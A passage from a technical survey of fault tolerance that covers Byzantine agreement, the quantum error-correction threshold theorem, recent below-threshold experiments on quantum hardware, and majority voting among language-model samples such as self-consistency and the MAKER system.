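That number is also enough. With four generals, one of them a traitor, each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he has. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two correct orders and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and compare the same three orders, so they reach the same decision. In a note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport credits Shostak with the method for four participants and Pease with extending it to larger groups. Handling f traitors takes at least f+1 rounds of messages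 in the worst case.

Signatures that nobody can forge remove the 3f+1 limit. Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order, because he would need the commander's signature on it. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants show them to each other and both follow a rule agreed in advance, such as retreating. Lamport and colleagues showed that signed messages make agreement possible with any number of traitors.

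The 3f+1 bound also covers random faults in large groups. In a group of 100, it allows 33 faulty participants. If each is independently faulty with probability 20%, the chance that more than 33 are faulty is about 0.07%. But a participant counts towards f if it misbehaves at any point in the protocol, so occasional errors by many different participants can exceed the limit. Participants can also agree on a wrong order, because the protocol passes on a loyal commander's mistakes. Some AI agent systems now use these protocols.

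| Guarantee | Faults allowed | Do faults continue? | What each part can see | What must not fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toom's rule | Random in place and time, with any effect | Yes | Itself and two neighbours | The update rule |
| Gács and Reif's computer | Random in place and time, with any effect | Yes | Nearby cells in its own and adjacent planes | The update rule and the common clock |
| Gács's one-dimensional automaton | Random in place and time, with any effect | Yes | Itself and its nearest neighbours | The update rule |
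| Dijkstra's ring | Any corruption of the stored numbers | No, they must stop | Itself and its left-hand neighbour | Each machine's program |
| Byzantine agreement without signatures | Any behaviour by at most f of 3f+1 participants | Yes | Messages from all participants | Message delivery and the loyal participants |
| Byzantine agreement with signatures | Any behaviour by any number of participants | Yes | Signed messages from all participants | Message delivery, the signatures and the loyal participants |

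## Stopping one fault from spreading: the quantum threshold theorem

Quantum computers can use a hierarchy like that of Gács's one-dimensional automaton, and researchers proved a threshold theorem for them in the late 1990s. The main difficulty is that checking for errors can easily do more harm than good, because the gates that carry out a check can turn one fault into several errors. Much of the theory is therefore about containing faults.

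### Why quantum data seemed beyond repair

A qubit can hold a superposition of 0 and 1, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². The qubit is then in the state that was measured, and the original amplitudes are lost.

Error correction seemed impossible for quantum computers. A designer cannot keep three copies of a qubit and take a vote, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown qubit. Measuring a qubit to check it for errors destroys its data. Errors are also continuous. A gate that should rotate a qubit's state by 90 degrees may rotate it by 90.1, and such deviations add up over a long computation. According to Shor's *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (1996), the best earlier result allowed t steps only if the inaccuracy of each gate was on the order of 1/t. That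 is no better than a machine without error correction.

Quantum codes get around these obstacles by spreading the data over several qubits, without copying it, and measuring only how the qubits relate to each other. The measurement also turns continuous errors into discrete ones.

### Finding an error without reading the data

The simplest quantum code uses three qubits and corrects one bit flip, an error that swaps 0 and 1. It stores α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ as α|000⟩ + β|111⟩. To encode the data qubit, a designer starts two more qubits at 0 and applies a CNOT (controlled-NOT) gate from the data qubit to each of them. A CNOT gate flips its target qubit if its control qubit is 1. This does not break the rule against copying quantum states, because the amplitudes α and β belong to the block as a whole, whereas three copies would each carry them independently. Measuring any one qubit in the block would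 destroy the amplitudes.

To find an error, the computer measures whether qubits 1 and 2 agree and whether qubits 2 and 3 agree, without measuring the value of any single qubit. The two results together are called the syndrome. All three qubits agree in both 000 and 111, so the syndrome contains no information about α and β, and the superposition survives. If qubit 1 flips, the state becomes α|100⟩ + β|011⟩, and qubit 1 disagrees with qubit 2 in both parts of the superposition.

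| Flipped qubit | Patterns in the superposition | Qubits 1 and 2 | Qubits 2 and 3 | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 000 and 111 | Agree | Agree | None |
| 1 | 100 and 011 | Disagree | Agree | Flip qubit 1 |
| 2 | 010 and 101 | Disagree | Disagree | Flip qubit 2 |
| 3 | 001 and 110 | Agree | Disagree | Flip qubit 3 |

If two qubits flip, the syndrome indicates the third, so the correction flips that one too and the whole block ends up flipped. If each qubit flips independently with probability p, the code fails with probability 3p² − 2p³, the same as a majority vote among three bits.

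Now suppose noise rotates qubit 1 by about 11.5 degrees instead of flipping it. The block is then in a superposition of the correct state, with amplitude √0.99, and the state with qubit 1 flipped, with amplitude 0.1. With probability 99%, the checks find agreement everywhere, and the measurement leaves the block in exactly the correct state. With probability 1%, the checks give the syndrome for qubit 1 and leave that qubit completely flipped, and the computer flips it back, which also restores the correct state.

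Unlike ordinary bits, qubits also suffer phase flips, which change α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ to α|0⟩ − β|1⟩. The three-qubit code cannot detect this, because α|000⟩ − β|111⟩ passes both checks. But a change of basis turns phase flips into bit flips, so a second set of checks can find them. Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill explain in *Quantum accuracy threshold for concatenated distance-3 codes* that any error on one qubit is a combination of no error, a bit flip, a phase flip and both flips together. Measuring the syndrome picks out one of these, so a code that corrects all of them corrects every possible error on a single qubit.

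Shor published a nine-qubit code with this property in 1995, and Andrew Steane followed with a seven-qubit code in 1996. Steane's code checks the parity of three groups of qubits: (4, 5, 6, 7), (2, 3, 6, 7) and (1, 3, 5, 7). If 1 stands for a failed check and 0 for a passed one, the three results, in order, give the position of the flipped qubit in binary. If qubit 5 flips, for example, the first and third checks fail, giving 101, which is binary for 5. A second set of checks on the same groups locates phase flips.

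### How a check can damage the data it protects

Aliferis and colleagues distinguish a fault, which is an operation that goes wrong, from an error, which is a damaged qubit in a block. Error correction works only if one fault does not cause more errors than the code can correct.

CNOT gates make it difficult to stop a fault from spreading. A CNOT gate flips its target qubit when its control qubit is 1, so a bit flip on the control spreads to the target. Phase flips spread in the opposite direction, from target to control. Flipping a target in the state |0⟩ + |1⟩ leaves it unchanged, but a phase flip turns that state into |0⟩ − |1⟩, which changes sign when flipped. The gate flips the target only in the part of the superposition where the control is 1, so only that part changes sign, which amounts to a phase flip on the control.

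The obvious way to measure a parity is to apply a CNOT gate from each data qubit in the group to a fresh helper qubit, called an ancilla. The ancilla then holds the parity, and the computer measures the ancilla. Shor warned that this can ruin the data if the ancilla fails halfway through.

Suppose the computer checks qubits 4, 5, 6 and 7 of Steane's code in this way, and the ancilla suffers a phase flip after interacting with qubits 4 and 5. The remaining two CNOT gates pass the phase flip back to qubits 6 and 7. When the computer next looks for phase flips, only the check on qubits 1, 3, 5 and 7 fails, because the other two checks include both flipped qubits. The syndrome is 001, so the computer wrongly flips the phase of qubit 1. Phase flips on qubits 1, 6 and 7 together reverse the phase of the encoded data and pass every check, so a single fault has corrupted the data in a way that no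 later check can detect.

This leads to the main design rule: one fault may cause at most one error in each block. The next round of correction can then remove the error, provided that no second fault has occurred by then. Gates that work properly also must not turn one existing error into two errors in the same block. For codes that correct t errors per block, *Fault-tolerance of ancilla preparation for logical Toffoli gate* (2010) defines a gate design as fault-tolerant if its logical error rate, the error rate of the encoded data, is proportional to p^(t+1) or smaller. (Quantum researchers usually write p for the component error rate ε.)

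### Safer ways to measure the syndrome

Shor solved this by giving each data qubit in the group its own ancilla. For a group of four, the computer prepares four ancillas in an equal superposition of 0000 and 1111, called a cat state after Schrödinger's cat. A change of basis turns this into an equal superposition of all patterns with an even number of 1s. The computer then applies a CNOT gate from each data qubit to its own ancilla and measures all four ancillas. The individual results are random, but the number of 1s is even if the check passes and odd if it fails. A fault in one of these CNOT gates can damage only one data qubit.

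The circuit that prepares the cat state can spread a fault to several of the state's qubits. The computer tests each cat state by checking that pairs of its qubits agree, and discards the state if they do not. A badly damaged cat state normally fails this test before it interacts with the data.

A fault can also produce a wrong syndrome, and the computer would then damage a good qubit by correcting it. To prevent this, the computer measures the syndrome repeatedly. With a code that corrects one error, Aliferis and colleagues consider it safe to act once the same syndrome has come up twice in a row.

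Steane's method uses a whole ancilla block encoded in the same seven-qubit code as the data. Seven CNOT gates, one for each position, copy any bit flips from the data to the same positions in the ancilla block. The computer measures the seven ancilla qubits and calculates all three parities from the results. Because the ancilla block starts in an equal superposition of encoded 0 and encoded 1, the results reveal the errors but nothing about the data. A similar procedure with the CNOT gates reversed finds phase flips.

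The computer must test the ancilla block too, using another encoded block. But the method takes fewer gates than Shor's and needs only one round of measurement. A fault that damages both the data and the syndrome affects them at the same position, so the wrong syndrome cannot cause an error elsewhere in the block.

The quantum computer does not have to reverse the errors it finds. In the design that Aliferis and colleagues analyse, an ordinary computer keeps a list of the errors, works out how later gates change them, and accounts for them when it reads the final result.

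### Computing without decoding

Shor showed how to compute directly on encoded data. Decoding the data before every gate would leave it unprotected just when a fault is likely. The safest method is to use transversal gates, which act on each position in a block separately. For example, an encoded CNOT between two seven-qubit blocks consists of seven ordinary CNOT gates, one between each pair of matching qubits. An error on qubit 3 of one block can spread to qubit 3 of the other block, but not to any other qubit. Each block then has at most one error, which the code can correct.

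Steane's code has transversal versions of the CNOT gate, the Hadamard gate (which exchanges bit flips and phase flips) and the S gate (which rotates the phase by 90 degrees). These gates are not enough for a useful quantum computer, because an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made of them. A universal set, which can approximate any quantum computation, needs at least one more gate, such as the T gate, which rotates the phase by 45 degrees.

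Bryan Eastin and Emanuel Knill proved in 2009 that no code that can detect every single-qubit error has a universal set of transversal gates. Roughly, this is because a universal set must produce arbitrarily small rotations of the encoded data. A transversal gate that does almost nothing consists of tiny changes to individual qubits, which the code detects as errors.

Designers get round this limit by preparing an ancilla called a magic state in advance. For the T gate, this ancilla is an equal superposition of 0 and 1 whose phase has been rotated by 45 degrees. The computer applies a CNOT gate from the data to the magic state, then measures the magic state. If the result is 0, the data has received the T gate. If the result is 1, the data has been rotated by 45 degrees in the wrong direction, and an S gate, which rotates it by 90 degrees, corrects this. The CNOT gate, the measurement and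 the S gate all have fault-tolerant encoded versions, so only the magic state needs special treatment.

Since the magic state contains no data, the computer can test it and throw it away if it is faulty. Aliferis and colleagues measure a property that identifies the correct state, look for errors, and then do both again. They accept the state only if the two measurements agree and neither search finds an error. Sergey Bravyi and Alexei Kitaev published another method in 2005, which distils a few accurate magic states from many inaccurate ones.

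Testing an ancilla by majority vote can fail if one error affects several of the votes. Shor's 1996 design used a prepared ancilla for the Toffoli gate, which flips a third bit if the first two are both 1. *Fault-tolerance of ancilla preparation for logical Toffoli gate* shows that a single bit flip in one ancilla block can reverse the parities on which this design votes, so the majority vote selects the wrong state. The paper proposes a modification. Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or use three encoded cat states for a similar task in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate*. One fault can corrupt the parities from only one cat state, so the other two still give the correct majority. Two faults can make the majority wrong, so tolerating more faults requires more cat states.

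### Why only pairs of faults matter

Once every operation follows the design rule, the threshold comes from counting faults. Aliferis and colleagues consider each encoded gate together with the error-correction steps immediately before and after it. They include the earlier steps because a fault there can leave an error that combines with a fault in the gate. If this unit contains at most one fault, the encoded gate works correctly.

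A failure therefore takes at least two faults in the same unit. If the unit contains A pairs of operations, and both operations in each pair are faulty with probability p², the encoded gate fails with probability at most Ap². Encoding helps whenever p is below 1/A, because Ap² is then lower than p.

In the design based on Steane's code, the largest unit is the encoded CNOT gate, which contains 575 operations, counting preparations, measurements and moments when a qubit waits. Four error-correction steps use 142 operations each, and the gate itself uses seven. These operations form 165,025 pairs. If every pair of faults were harmful, the threshold would be about 6 × 10⁻⁶. But many are harmless, such as two faults in the same error-correction step before the gate, and a computer search found only 35,235 harmful pairs. After allowing for triple faults and discarded ancillas, Aliferis and colleagues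 proved that the threshold is at least 2.73 × 10⁻⁵, or one fault in about 36,600 operations.

This proof assumes that faults occur at random places but allows their effects to be the worst possible. If the effects are random too, the same design reduces errors when the fault rate is below about 9.4 × 10⁻⁵. That figure covers only one level of encoding and is not a proven threshold.

### Encoding the encoded data

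One level of encoding reduces the error rate from p to about Ap², which is still too high for a very long computation. Concatenation reduces it further by replacing every qubit in the block with a block of its own, and every operation in the encoded gate with an encoded version. The same counting argument then applies, with the first level's error rate of about Ap² in place of p.

If p_L is the error rate after L levels, then p_(L+1) ≤ A(p_L)². Multiplying both sides by A gives Ap_(L+1) ≤ (Ap_L)². With p_th = 1/A, this means that each level squares the ratio of the error rate to the threshold, so

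p_L ≤ p_th (p/p_th)^(2^L).

The exponent doubles with each level, so the error rate falls double-exponentially. The table assumes p = 10⁻⁵ and a threshold of 10⁻⁴. The last column gives the maximum number of operations in an encoded CNOT gate in the design based on Steane's code, not counting rejected ancillas.

| Levels | Error rate per encoded gate, at most | Gates possible with a 1% risk of failure | Qubits per block | Operations per encoded CNOT, at most |
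|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 | 7 | 291 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁸ | 1 million | 49 | about 85,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻¹² | 10 billion | 343 | about 25 million |
| 4 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10¹⁸ | 2,401 | about 7 billion |

The first levels reduce the error rate little because p is only ten times lower than the threshold. If p were 10⁻⁶, two levels would bring the error rate down to 10⁻¹². If p is above the threshold, the bound gets worse with every level, so the formula no longer guarantees anything.

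The overhead is large but grows slowly with the length of the computation. For N gates, the error rate per gate has to be about 1/N, so 2^L has to grow in proportion to log N. If each level multiplies the number of operations by at most ℓ, L levels multiply it by ℓ^L, which equals (2^L)^(log₂ ℓ). The total is therefore proportional to at most

N (log N)^(log₂ ℓ).

Growth by a power of the logarithm is called polylogarithmic. With ℓ = 291 the power is about 8, compared with 1 for von Neumann's multiplexing.

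The proof has to justify treating an encoded gate as a single component at the next level. Aliferis and colleagues imagine a perfect decoder after each inner block and move it backwards through the circuit, one encoded gate at a time. Each inner gate becomes a single faulty gate if it contains a harmful combination of faults, and a perfect gate otherwise. This reduces the two-level circuit to a one-level circuit, for which the result is already known, and the same step works at every higher level.

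Neighbouring units share an error-correction step, so a fault there can contribute to two failures. Three faults, one of them in the shared step, can make both units count as bad. The proof treats this as one failure unless the earlier unit would still be bad without the shared step. The failures that remain are independent, as the formula requires.

### Who proved the theorem

Shor's 1996 design used larger blocks for longer computations instead of concatenation. It did not yet have a fixed threshold, because a computation of s steps needed an error rate below about 1/(log s)⁴. Going from a million steps to a trillion therefore required gates 16 times more accurate. This was still a great improvement on a limit of 1/s, which would require gates a million times more accurate.

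Aharonov and Ben-Or, Kitaev, and Knill, Raymond Laflamme and Wojciech Zurek soon showed that a fixed error rate is enough. Aharonov and Ben-Or, like Kitaev, considered codes that correct at least two errors per block. Knill, Laflamme and Zurek considered codes that correct only one, which need fewer gates, but they stated their criterion for the threshold without proving it. Aliferis and colleagues supplied a proof in 2005, with a threshold of 2.73 × 10⁻⁵, the highest anyone had proved at the time. Knill had numerical evidence that a different design could tolerate error rates of about 3%, roughly a thousand times higher. Surface codes, which most hardware experiments now use, reduce errors by enlarging a single block.

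### What the quantum theorem assumes

Gács's point that stored information needs constant repair applies to qubits too, so the computer has to correct many blocks in parallel. It also needs a steady supply of fresh ancillas, or a way to reset used ones.

Noise must also be weak and local enough that faults rarely damage many qubits together, but faults need not be completely independent. Aliferis and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for qubits that share an environment with a long memory, which can correlate faults across space and time. The limit then applies to the amplitude of a fault instead of its probability. Because probability is the square of amplitude, an amplitude limit of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a probability of 10⁻¹⁰.

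The stricter limit allows for interference, in which the amplitudes of different faults add before being squared to give a probability. A hundred equal amplitudes with the same phase produce 10,000 times the probability of one, rather than the 100 times that adding probabilities would give. Aliferis and colleagues think such an alignment is implausible. They also point out that combinations of faults with different syndromes cannot interfere, which might allow a better proof.

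Other assumptions make the threshold higher or the proof simpler, but a threshold exists without them. The 2.73 × 10⁻⁵ figure assumes that any two qubits can interact directly, measurements are as fast as gates, and qubits never leave the two states used for computing. It also assumes that an ordinary computer processes the syndromes instantly and without errors. If that computer is noisy too, a threshold still exists, but the last step in decoding the answer to a single bit can fail, so the final error cannot fall below roughly the component error rate. Von Neumann found the same limit for a machine whose answer comes from one component.

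## Thresholds measured in quantum hardware

The threshold theorem predicts that a larger code protects its data better than a smaller one below the threshold, and worse above it. Since 2024, several groups have tested this by comparing codes of different sizes on the same quantum processor. Most of them used the surface code.

### The surface code and the suppression factor

A surface code stores one logical qubit in a square grid of d × d data qubits. Another d²−1 ancilla qubits sit between them, and each repeatedly checks the parity of the four data qubits around it, or two at the edges. Half of the checks detect bit flips and the other half phase flips. Each check involves only neighbouring qubits, so the code fits on a flat chip without long wires.

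The number d is the code distance, the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can change the encoded data without failing a check. In the surface code, such errors form a chain from one edge of the grid to the opposite edge. The decoder looks at the failed checks and picks the likeliest errors behind them. If errors cover more than half of a chain, the decoder finds it more likely that the other part of the chain is wrong, and its correction completes the chain. For odd d this takes at least (d+1)/2 errors, so the logical error rate at distance d is roughly

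P_d ≈ C (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2),

where C is a constant. Raising d by two adds one to the exponent and so divides the logical error rate by Λ = p_th/p, which is called the suppression factor. If p is above the threshold, Λ is below 1 and every enlargement makes the data less safe.

Simulations in *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) put the surface code's threshold between 0.50% and 1.14% per gate, depending on the assumptions about noise. The introductory guide *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) gives an upper limit of about 10.9% if the checks are perfect.

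A real machine has no single p, because its gates, measurements and idle qubits all err at different rates. Experimenters therefore measure Λ directly.

### Machines below the threshold

*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) reported the first clear case of below-threshold error correction, on a 105-qubit superconducting chip called Willow. The team stored a known state, ran up to 250 rounds of checks, and counted how often the decoded result was wrong. They tested one distance-7 code, and four distance-5 and nine distance-3 codes on parts of the same grid. Each increase of two in distance divided the error rate by 2.14, and the rate at distance 7 was 0.143% per round. The logical qubit kept its data 2.4 times as long as its best physical qubit.

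The choice of small codes affects the result. Google's earlier experiment, *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022), compared a distance-5 code with four distance-3 codes that all contained the central qubit. In one dataset that qubit was unusually noisy, which hurt the small codes most and made the large code look better than it was.

Google also deliberately added small rotation errors to Willow's qubits. Normally, about 8% of the checks detect an error in each round. As the added errors raised this share, the larger codes lost their advantage, and the curves for the three distances crossed at about 20%.

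A team at the University of Science and Technology of China followed in December 2025 with Zuchongzhi 3.2, a 107-qubit superconducting chip. Their paper in *Physical Review Letters* describes a distance-7 surface code, and Quantum Computing Report gives its suppression factor as 1.40. The team used microwaves to suppress leakage, in which a qubit leaves the two states used for computing. This method may need less wiring than others, according to The Quantum Insider's *China Demonstrates Quantum Error Correction Using Microwaves, Narrowing Gap With Google* (2025).

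In *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer*, Bluvstein, Geim and colleagues (2025) used up to 448 rubidium atoms held in place by laser light. Over four rounds, their distance-5 surface code had an error rate of 0.62% per round, 2.14 times lower than at distance 3. About half of the errors came from atoms that escaped. The readout shows which atoms are missing, which makes decoding easier. They estimate that the threshold would be about 1.15 times lower over many rounds, and lower by another factor of 1.1 with about one logical gate per round. That would reduce the suppression factor from 2.14 to about 1.7.

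The strongest suppression so far comes from Quantinuum's Helios processor, which uses barium ions as qubits. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) ran colour codes, which place data qubits at the corners of hexagons that tile a triangle. Each hexagon defines checks on its corner qubits for both bit flips and phase flips. The smallest such code is Steane's seven-qubit code. The error rate per round was 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ at distance 3, 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 5 and 5 × 10⁻⁶ at distance 7, which gives a suppression factor of about 12. The distance-7 code has 37 data qubits, or 73 qubits with its ancillas.

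The last of these error rates is uncertain because it is based on three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds each. Its 68% confidence interval runs from 3 to 9 errors per million rounds, so the step from distance 5 to distance 7 may have reduced the error rate by as little as a factor of four. Helios is also much slower than Willow, taking milliseconds per round rather than 1.1 microseconds.

The last column of the table shows how much the distance would have to rise to reduce errors another thousandfold, if the suppression factor stayed the same.

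| Machine | Qubits | Code | Distances compared | Suppression factor | Rise in distance for 1,000 times fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuchongzhi 3.2 | Superconducting | Surface | Up to 7 | 1.40 | 42 |
| Willow | Superconducting | Surface | 3, 5, 7 | 2.14 | 20 |
| Harvard-led system | Neutral atoms | Surface | 3, 5 | 2.14 | 20 |
| Helios | Trapped ions | Colour | 3, 5, 7 | 12 | 6 |

### A machine near the threshold

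McLauchlan, Nixon and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Corrected Memory and Logic on a Heavy-Hex Superconducting-Qubit Processor*, tested a related code on ibm_boston, a 156-qubit IBM chip. A typical two-qubit gate on this chip errs about 0.3% of the time, but a few components are 10 to 100 times noisier than the rest. A 7×7 code has to cover nearly the whole chip, including the noisy components.

McLauchlan and colleagues redesigned the checks to bypass the two worst qubits and their connections. This reduced the logical error rate by up to 28%, even with a decoder that already had detailed information about the noise. The 7×7 code then did about as well as the average 5×5 code. The average 3×3 code still beat both, because many of the 3×3 codes avoid the bad components. A machine can therefore have a low typical error rate and still not be below the threshold.

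### IBM's 70 logical qubits

In July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced that they had run an error-corrected computation on 70 logical qubits that classical computers could not perform. The revised version of the underlying paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026), describes 64 logical qubits on 76 physical ones, again on IBM's Boston chip.

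They needed only 12 extra qubits because their code detects errors without correcting them. They threw away every run in which a check failed, which left about 0.04% of the runs. This made usable results 990 times rarer but raised the fidelity, a measure of how close the final state is to the intended one, by a factor of 131, to 0.38.

Because runs that fail a check are discarded, the number of runs needed per sample grows exponentially with the length of the computation. The 1,389 published samples took about 3.6 million runs. If the circuit were twice as long and its two halves passed their checks independently, the same number of runs would produce half a sample on average. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that error detection alone cannot scale indefinitely. Their experiment did not compare codes of increasing distance, so it does not test a threshold.

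Classical simulations soon overturned the claim about classical computers too. Other researchers simulated the 70-qubit circuit in about 159 GPU-hours. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, then sampled the 64-qubit circuit on eight GPUs in 864 seconds, compared with 870 seconds for IBM's chip. Their samples have a guaranteed fidelity of at least 0.908, compared with 0.349 for the hardware. They attribute the ease of simulation partly to the checks, because the T gates that make the circuit hard to simulate can go only where the checks cannot detect them. Those places are mostly late in the circuit, where T gates add little difficulty.

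### Computing with protected qubits

The suppression factors in the table come from memory experiments, which preserve a logical qubit without computing anything. Lavasani and colleagues also tested encoded two-qubit gates on Helios. At distance 5, the gates had an error rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ per gate. That is less than twice the memory's error rate at the same distance, which is the fairer comparison, and more than ten times the memory's rate at distance 7. The same gates on unprotected qubits had an error rate of 9.5 × 10⁻⁴, so encoding reduced errors by a factor of about 14. At distance 3, encoding barely helped. Testing the gates at distance 7 would take 146 qubits, more than Helios has.

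Those gates did not include the T gate, and Lavasani and colleagues say the next step is to demonstrate below the threshold that accurate magic states can be prepared for it. Bluvstein and colleagues ran a universal set of encoded gates on their atoms, but they used small codes and discarded some of the runs.

Bluvstein and colleagues also measured how often a computation should stop to check for errors. Their logical CNOT gates worked best with about three gates per round of checks. The checks are noisy, so running them after every gate adds errors, but running them too rarely lets errors accumulate. Designers of noisy classical circuits face the same choice when deciding how many restoring layers to put between computing layers.

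The decoder also has to keep up with the machine, because some gates depend on earlier decoded results. If it falls behind, the backlog can slow the computation exponentially. On a 72-qubit sister chip of Willow, Google's decoder kept pace for a million rounds at distance 5, with an average delay of 63 microseconds. This speed required a less accurate decoder, but the suppression factor was still about 2.0. Lavasani and colleagues decoded their results after the experiment, though they showed that some of their decoders would have been fast enough.

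### Fewer physical qubits per logical qubit

Google estimates that a surface code on hardware like Willow would need distance 27, or 1,457 physical qubits for one logical qubit, to reach one error per million rounds. Better components quickly reduce the number of qubits needed, because halving the physical error rates would divide the logical error rate of the same code by 2¹⁴, or about 16,000.

The number of physical qubits a surface code needs per logical qubit grows with the square of its distance. No code on a flat grid can scale better if all its checks are between neighbouring qubits. Sergey Bravyi, David Poulin and Barbara Terhal proved in 2010 that n physical qubits in such a code can store k logical qubits at distance d only if kd² is at most a constant times n, so n/k must grow at least in proportion to d².

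Codes with long-range connections are not subject to this limit. In 2013 Daniel Gottesman proved that the overhead can stay constant however long the computation is, provided that the component error rate is below a threshold. He used quantum versions of the low-density parity-check codes in Taylor's memories. The number of logical qubits in a block of such a code grows in proportion to the size of the block. The ancillas needed for encoded gates could still make up most of the qubits, so Gottesman's scheme performs only a few gates at a time, which makes the computation slower.

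Even at moderate sizes, some codes need far fewer physical qubits than the surface code. In 2024 IBM researchers published a code that stores 12 logical qubits at distance 12 in 288 physical qubits, including ancillas. A surface code of the same distance needs 287 physical qubits for a single logical qubit. However, the IBM code requires each qubit to connect to six others, some of them far away on the chip.

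Ions and atoms can move during a computation, which makes such connections easier. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) tested two codes on Helios. Each holds two logical qubits, one using 10 data qubits at distance 3 and the other using 20 at distance 6. The larger code reduced the error rate per round by a factor of about 4.5. Bluvstein and colleagues ran circuits with a code that holds six logical qubits in 16 data qubits.

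### Correlated noise

The mathematician Gil Kalai has argued since the 2000s that large quantum computers will fail because their errors are not independent enough. He conjectures that in highly entangled systems, many qubits inevitably tend to fail together. If he is right, the probability of (d+1)/2 simultaneous errors does not fall exponentially with d, and enlarging a code eventually stops helping.

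The threshold theorem allows some correlated noise. Dorit Aharonov, Alexei Kitaev and John Preskill proved in 2006 that a threshold exists even if noise acts jointly on pairs of distant qubits, as long as this noise is weak enough and decays fast enough with distance. In two dimensions it has to decay faster than 1/r², where r is the distance between the qubits. The number of qubits at distance r from a given qubit is proportional to r. The total noise that qubit shares with all the others therefore stays bounded as the machine grows if the noise decays as 1/r³, but grows without limit if the noise decays only as 1/r².

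Kalai claims that real noise violates the conditions of such theorems, so only experiments can settle the dispute. The results so far mostly go against him. On Helios, check results were correlated only within a round and between neighbouring rounds. The number of errors per run in Bluvstein and colleagues' system closely matched a simulation with independent errors. Google tested the scaling law at larger distances with repetition codes, which correct either bit flips or phase flips but not both. At distance 15, halving the rate of detected errors made logical errors 250 times rarer, close to the factor of 2⁸, or 256, that the formula predicts.

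Leakage is a major source of the correlated errors that do occur. A leaked qubit can stay outside its two computing states for many rounds and disturb every qubit it interacts with. When Google removed leakage from the data qubits in each round, detected errors fell by only 12%, but the suppression factor rose by 35%. Lavasani and colleagues use lasers to push leaked ions back into the computing states. This turns a lasting fault into an ordinary error, and it reduced the logical error rate fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5.

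Rare bursts of errors are harder to deal with. On Google's earlier chips, high-energy impacts, such as those from cosmic rays, struck about every ten seconds and kept the logical error rate of repetition codes from falling below about 10⁻⁶. Google redesigned the superconducting junctions to resist them. On the newer chip, the error rate fell exponentially with code distance, as expected, up to about distance 15, but levelled off at about 10⁻¹⁰ at larger distances. In 20 billion rounds, Google recorded six large bursts, about one per hour. Each affected around 30 neighbouring qubits and faded within about 400 microseconds. These bursts differ from the earlier impacts, and Google does not know what causes them.

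A burst violates the condition that simultaneous errors on many qubits be exponentially rare. But a burst of limited size need not rule out a threshold, because a quantum code much wider than the burst could in principle recover, as Gács's automaton does from dense clusters of errors. Google's distance-29 code made no errors, which Google attributes to luck in decoding the worst bursts.

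## Voting among language model samples

A language model can answer the same question differently each time because it picks each word at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. A designer can therefore collect as many votes from a single model as they will pay for. An ordinary program can count these votes almost without error, whereas von Neumann's voting gates were themselves unreliable.

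### Self-consistency and panels of models

In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, which has a model solve a problem several times and selects the most common final answer. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The right answer does not need a majority to be selected. For example, it usually wins if it comes up 40% of the time and no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time.

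Self-consistency depends on wrong answers differing from sample to sample. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that slips in reasoning tend to differ between samples, whereas a gap in the model's knowledge produces similar errors every time. Voting therefore helps more with maths problems than with recalling facts.

A panel of different models may share fewer gaps. Patel and colleagues describe a system in which three models criticise each other until they agree, which raised accuracy on a set of PhD-level science questions from 46.9% to 68.2%. But models that read each other's answers no longer vote independently. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Kurni, 2026) points out that even separate models can share an error if they work from the same wrong document.

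Self-consistency votes once, at the end of a problem. On a long task this fails because hardly any sample gets every step right, which is also why a single vote fails over long copying chains. The alternative is to vote on each step.

### MAKER: one model call per move

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built MAKER, a system that uses voting at every step, and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In an earlier study, leading models had solved the puzzle reliably only up to five or six disks, or 63 moves at most.

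MAKER uses separate model calls for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of every disk and a method for finding the next move. Under this method, if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place.

The model returns both the move and the resulting positions. MAKER samples answers until one has k more votes than any other, then passes the winning positions to the next step. Answers count as the same only if both the move and the positions match exactly, so the vote protects the positions as well as the move.

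Before counting votes, MAKER throws away answers that are too long or in the wrong format and samples again. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging. They chose not to repair badly formatted answers because they had noticed that such answers often came from confused reasoning.

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each sample is right with probability p, and all wrong samples give the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, because different wrong answers would split the wrong votes. Voting stops when either answer leads by k votes.

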